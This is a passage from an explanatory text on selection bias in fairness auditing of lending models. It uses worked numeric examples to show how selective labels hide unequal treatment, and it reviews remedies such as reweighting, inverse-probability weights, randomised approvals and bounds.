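- D-BIAS, which Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, describes, draws a network of likely causal links between features. The user can weaken or delete links that seem unfair, and the tool generates a new dataset. This is closer to bias mitigation than to inspection.

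Whichever tool a bank uses, it should repeat each comparison with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compared pairs of audits that differed only in the seed. Even when everyone's group was known, the two audits recommended different methods in 53.8% of cases. A change in disparate impact after a new imputation step could easily be due to the seed instead.

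## Selection bias: people missing from the data

*Selection bias* is a systematic difference between the people in a dataset and the people on whom the bank will use the model. A bank that deletes incomplete applications can count the rows it dropped, but selection bias is harder to notice because the missing people may never have had a row.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) suggests the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of selection bias. The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose benefit recipients for audits, and it falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The model's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If Dutch people were quicker to report foreigners than each other for the same offence, the data would have contained too many fraudulent foreigners and too few fraudulent Dutch people.

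### Similar problems with different causes

An *imbalanced* dataset is not necessarily biased. If 95% of a bank's applicants would repay, a faithful sample has 19 repayers for every defaulter. A dataset with equal numbers from each group can still be biased if the people in it are not typical of their groups.

*Label bias* occurs when people are in the data but have the wrong labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of medical records that miss illnesses because some patients receive substandard care.

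A representative sample can also go out of date as the population changes. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) counts this as a form of selection bias, but collecting newer records is a simpler remedy than other forms require. A lender that retrains its model every month on the loans it approved has up-to-date data, but that data still leaves out the people it refused.

Favier and colleagues describe selection bias with one number per group, assuming that a person's chance of being in the data depends only on their group and label:

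odds of the favourable label in the data = δ × true odds

Here δ is the share of people with the favourable label who get into the data, divided by the same share for people with the unfavourable label. If repayers are twice as likely as defaulters to get in, δ is 2.

### A lender that sees only its own loans

A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. They also occur in bail decisions, because only defendants the court releases can fail to return (Kallus and Zhou, 2018, *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*). The statistical problem is much older than fairness toolkits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1979 economics article on sample selection bias.

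Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 400 | 100 |
| Approved and repaid | 320 | 80 |
| Repayment rate among approved people | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate | 40% | 10% |
| Share of would-be repayers approved | 64% | 16% |

The lender gives AIF360 the data on its 500 loans, with repayment as the favourable label. Both groups repaid 80% of their loans, so statistical parity difference is 0 and disparate impact is 1. Reweighing therefore gives every loan a weight of 1. Resampling the loans until group and label are unrelated would not help either, because they are unrelated already. Yet among people who would have repaid, those in group A were four times as likely to get a loan as those in group B.

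Favier and colleagues' formula shows how the difference disappears. In it, δ is the approval rate of applicants who would repay divided by that of applicants who would default. The lender approved 64% and 16% of these applicants in group A, and 16% and 4% in group B, so δ is 4 in both groups. In each group, the odds of repayment are 1 to 1 among applicants and 4 to 1 among borrowers. Because δ is a ratio, it is the same for both groups even though the lender approved each type of applicant in group B at a quarter of the rate in group A.

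A better metric cannot solve this. A second lender might have only 500 applicants from group A and 125 from group B, of whom 400 and 100 would repay. It also approves 400 and 100 people, and 320 and 80 of them repay. This lender approves 80% of each group and 80% of the would-be repayers in each group. Its loan records could match the first lender's line by line. Any metric calculated from those records would then give both lenders the same result, although only the first treats the groups differently. The same is true of the bias scan and of any explanation of a model trained on these records.

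If the first lender kept the applications it refused, it could make "approved" the favourable label, and AIF360 would then report a disparate impact of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. To calculate the 64% and 16%, however, the lender would also need to know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. In this example, 180 of the 600 people refused in group A would have repaid, as would 420 of the 900 refused in group B. Even complete application records leave out people who never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal.

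### What AIX360 can show

Alikhademi and colleagues remarked in 2021 that AIX360 may miss selection bias. Its data explanations can reveal some oddities inside a dataset. ProtoDash's prototypes might show the lender that few of its typical borrowers come from group B, or that one borrower resembles nobody else. But the second lender has the same imbalance without this kind of selection problem, so the imbalance alone is weak evidence of selection bias.

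ProtoDash is more useful if the lender has an outside reference population, such as a sample of all applicants or a census. It can then choose prototypes from the borrowers to represent that population, and the remaining distance shows how well they represent it. In the earlier ProtoDash example, the four applicants had 1, 2, 3 and 9 late payments. Suppose the lender approved only the first three. With the same kernel, the squared distance between the borrowers' prototypes and all four applicants cannot fall below 0.0625, however many prototypes ProtoDash picks, because no borrower resembles the applicant with 9 late payments. If that applicant were among the candidates, the distance could fall to 0.

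This comparison uses only features, so it can show who is missing but not whether they would have repaid. A lender with complete applications could also train BRCG on the labels "approved" and "refused", in the same way as on kept and deleted rows.

### When a fairness constraint repairs the data

Under some conditions, a fairness constraint can make up for people missing from the training data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a case in which people from a disadvantaged group B who have the favourable label are less likely to be included. They ask whether training on the biased data can still find the most accurate rule for the true population.

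Suppose the best rule is wrong about a third of the people in each group. Of 90 people in group B it would approve, 60 would repay and 30 would default. If the training data includes all of these defaulters but only a third of the repayers, it contains 30 defaulters and 20 repayers. An algorithm that only minimises errors will then refuse everyone in group B.

Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, can prevent this. The repayers go missing at random, so the best rule still approves the same share of the remaining repayers in both groups and satisfies the constraint. A rule that refused everyone in group B would have to refuse every repayer in group A as well, which would cause many errors there. Blum and Stangl prove that the best rule wins if:

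(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η)β − η) > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best rule, and β is the share of group B's repayers who stay in the data. If r is 1/4 and η and β are both 1/3, the left side is 0.22, so the method works. When group B is less than half of the population and η is below 1/3, the method works as long as any of group B's repayers remain in the data.

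Other fairness constraints are less reliable. Suppose that half of each group would repay, some rule predicts repayment perfectly, and half of group B's repayers are missing from the data. That rule would approve half of group A but only a third of the people left in group B, so a constraint requiring equal approval rates rules it out. Equalized odds works when people are missing but fails when some of group B's repayers are also mislabeled.

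Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting group B's records until its favourable rate matches group A's. This corrects for missing people or wrong labels alone, but it can fail when the data has both. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group B would repay. The data includes all 200, but 100 of them are wrongly labelled as defaulters, and it includes only 200 of the 600 real defaulters. Of the 400 records, 100 have the favourable label, which matches the true rate of 25%. As in the lending example, reweighting changes nothing because the rate already looks right.

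The theorem needs strong assumptions: both groups have the same base rate, the best rule makes errors equally often in both, and data is unlimited. It also assumes that repayers go missing regardless of their features, which is the hardest assumption for a lender to accept because lenders choose borrowers based on their features. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data, but only where the best classifier is itself fair and robust.

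In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested how much data is needed for the theory to hold. They simulated a population in which 20% of people belonged to the minority and 40% of labels were noise. They then deleted some of the minority's favourable records and trained a logistic regression with only seven parameters. For the fairness method, they used Fairlearn's grid search, which is based on the same reductions approach as AIF360's version, with an equalized odds constraint.

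| Training records | Average agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 3,000 records, the constraint did worse than ordinary training when 20% or less of the minority's favourable records were missing. German Credit has only 1,000 records, so a user could not rely on the theorem there.

Unequal base rates caused more damage than small samples. With 30,000 records, 40% of the minority's favourable records missing, and base rates of 50% for the minority and 80% for the majority, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on only 42% of minority cases, which is worse than random guessing. The constraint excludes the best rule in this case because that rule has different true positive rates for the two groups.

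### When equal treatment in the records is unequal in practice

Kallus and Zhou study selection that depends on people's features, which is closer to what a lender does. They show that a correction can leave the original unfairness in place, or bring it back, if past lenders gave one group more *benefit of the doubt*.

Suppose each group has 60 people who would repay, ten in each score band from the 40s to the 90s. A lender approved all 60 in group A, but only the 30 in group B with scores of at least 70. A bank uses these records to set score cutoffs that let through two thirds of the known repayers in each group.

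| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Known repayers | 60 | 30 |
| Cutoff that lets through two thirds of them | 60 | 80 |
| All people who would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Share of them above the cutoff | 67% | 33% |

Equal opportunity difference is 0 in the bank's records and −0.33 among all applicants. A single cutoff would have treated the groups equally, so the correction caused the gap. Group B's known repayers have high scores because the old lender required high scores from group B, and the bank's correction now does the same.

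In Kallus and Zhou's simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the naive correction always set a higher cutoff for the disadvantaged group than a correction with complete data did. They also trained a model on records from the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme to predict who was carrying a weapon. They adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. For the city as a whole, they estimated that the rate would be 11% for white people, 14% for black people, 15% for black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

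These city-wide figures are rough. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match the population of each precinct by race, and assumed that the people stopped were otherwise typical of their race and precinct. Police are supposed to stop people who look suspicious, so this assumption is unlikely to be quite true.

### Tests of mitigation under selection bias

A metric can also cause a mitigation method to stop at the wrong point. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants with strong credit files, 80 of whom would repay, and 100 with weak files, 20 of whom would repay. The data includes everyone in group A but is missing three quarters of group B's repayers. That leaves group B with 40 people with strong files and 85 with weak ones.

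A correct model gives everyone with a strong file an 80% chance and everyone with a weak file a 20% chance. In the data, its average prediction is 50% for people from group A and 39% for people from group B, a gap of 11 percentage points even though the model is right about both groups. A method that adjusts predictions until the gap is 0 has to give group B scores that are too high.

Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if selection bias harmed only one group, the correct model will usually show a gap between the groups in the biased data, even when their true rates are equal. Label bias does not cause this problem, because it leaves everyone's features unchanged.

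Wick and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations. They made protected-group members with the favourable label less likely to appear in the training data, then tested several models on data without this bias. The ordinary model was unfair to the protected group. Reweighing and an in-processing method similar to AIF360's prejudice remover overcorrected and were unfair to the other group. As selection bias increased, all three became less fair and less accurate.

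Favier and colleagues are inconsistent about reweighing in these results. In one passage they agree that it overshot, and in another they write that it dealt with selection bias as their theory predicts. They predict this because reweighing's formula reverses one kind of selection bias, the kind that leaves the overall favourable rate unchanged.

They also tested four AIF360 methods on artificial data in which both groups had the same rate of favourable outcomes before bias was added. Adversarial debiasing was the best method against label bias, but under selection bias it treated one group much worse than the other. Learned fair representations followed a similar pattern but made poorer predictions. The disparate impact remover was less affected, possibly because the artificial features were independent of one another given the group and label, which suits a method that repairs each feature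 separately.

Reweighing did worse against selection bias than the researchers had expected. They suspect that their random forest responded weakly to the weights. AIF360's medical example supports this explanation, since the same weights improved logistic regression far more than they improved a random forest.

In all of these experiments, the researchers added a known bias to data for which they had the true answers. A bank knows neither the bias in its data nor the true answers, so it cannot tell from its own fairness score whether a method has corrected the bias or overcorrected it.

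### Learning about the people who are missing

Every remedy adds information from outside the biased sample, or an assumption that takes its place.

A *reference sample* describes the population on whom the bank will use the model. It does not have to include outcomes. Wick and colleagues trained a model on biased, simulated data with labels, and added a penalty for any difference between the groups' average predictions on a second, unbiased set without labels:

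prediction error + η × (average prediction for one group − average prediction for the other)²

This model stayed almost perfectly fair at every level of selection bias. A bank could use all its past applications as the second set. However, the penalty assumes that the groups really have equal rates, and the sample must be representative. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called the need for a representative sample a critical limitation because it is not obvious how to gather such data.

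*Inverse-probability weights* make each approved person stand for similar people whom the lender refused. The weight is 1 divided by the chance of approval for someone with the same features and group. Kallus and Zhou recommend this when the lender has kept all its applications. In the two-group lending example, suppose that each group has 400 applicants with strong files and 600 with weak ones:

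| | A, strong | A, weak | B, strong | B, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Approved | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Approved and repaid | 304 | 16 | 76 | 4 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 7.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Estimated number who would repay | 380 | 120 | 380 | 120 |

The estimates add up to 500 in each group, so the lender can now calculate that it approved 64% of the would-be repayers in group A and 16% in group B.

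The method assumes that approved and refused people with the same recorded features would repay equally often, which statisticians call *missing at random*. This assumption fails if loan officers picked the more reliable applicants based on unrecorded interviews. Kallus and Zhou add that it can fail if creditworthy applicants go to another lender. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval, because weighting can't represent a group in which nobody was approved. Large weights also make the estimate sensitive to a few people's outcomes. Four people in the last column stand for 120, and if two more of the 20 borrowers had repaid, the estimate would be 180.

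A bank could instead train a model to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness when only approved people have labels. It splits the true fairness measure into the part the bank can observe and the error from predicted labels, and uses the predictor's confidence to work out when the true measure is acceptable. In partly simulated environments, its algorithm was about as fair and effective as one that knew every outcome. The method's success for a real lender depends on whether the predictor's confidence is justified for applicants unlike those in its training data.

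*Randomised approvals* avoid that assumption. If the lender in the example had approved a random 5% of the people it would otherwise have refused, it would have made 30 extra loans in group A and 45 in group B. On average, 9 and 21 of these would be repaid, and multiplying by 20 gives the true figures of 180 and 420. Such small numbers vary by chance, but the estimated share of would-be repayers approved would still typically fall between roughly 53% and 80% in group A and between 13% and 22% in group B.

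The choice has to be random, and the people chosen have to accept the loans. On average, 45 of the 75 extra loans would default, which would cost the bank money and harm the borrowers. A lender could limit the experiment to applicants just below its cutoff, but it would then learn nothing about those further below it.

When none of this is possible, the lender can calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that fit what it knows. With no assumption about the refused applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. The lender may therefore have approved between 35% and 100% of the applicants who would repay in group A, and between 8% and 100% in group B. These ranges are too wide to show which group fared worse.

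A modest assumption makes the bounds useful. Suppose the lender accepts that refused applicants would repay no more often than the 80% rate among approved ones, and has evidence from other lenders that at least 30% would repay. The ranges narrow to between 40% and 64% for group A and between 10% and 23% for group B. Because the ranges no longer overlap, the lender knows that it approved a smaller share of group B's reliable applicants, even though disparate impact in its loan records is exactly 1.
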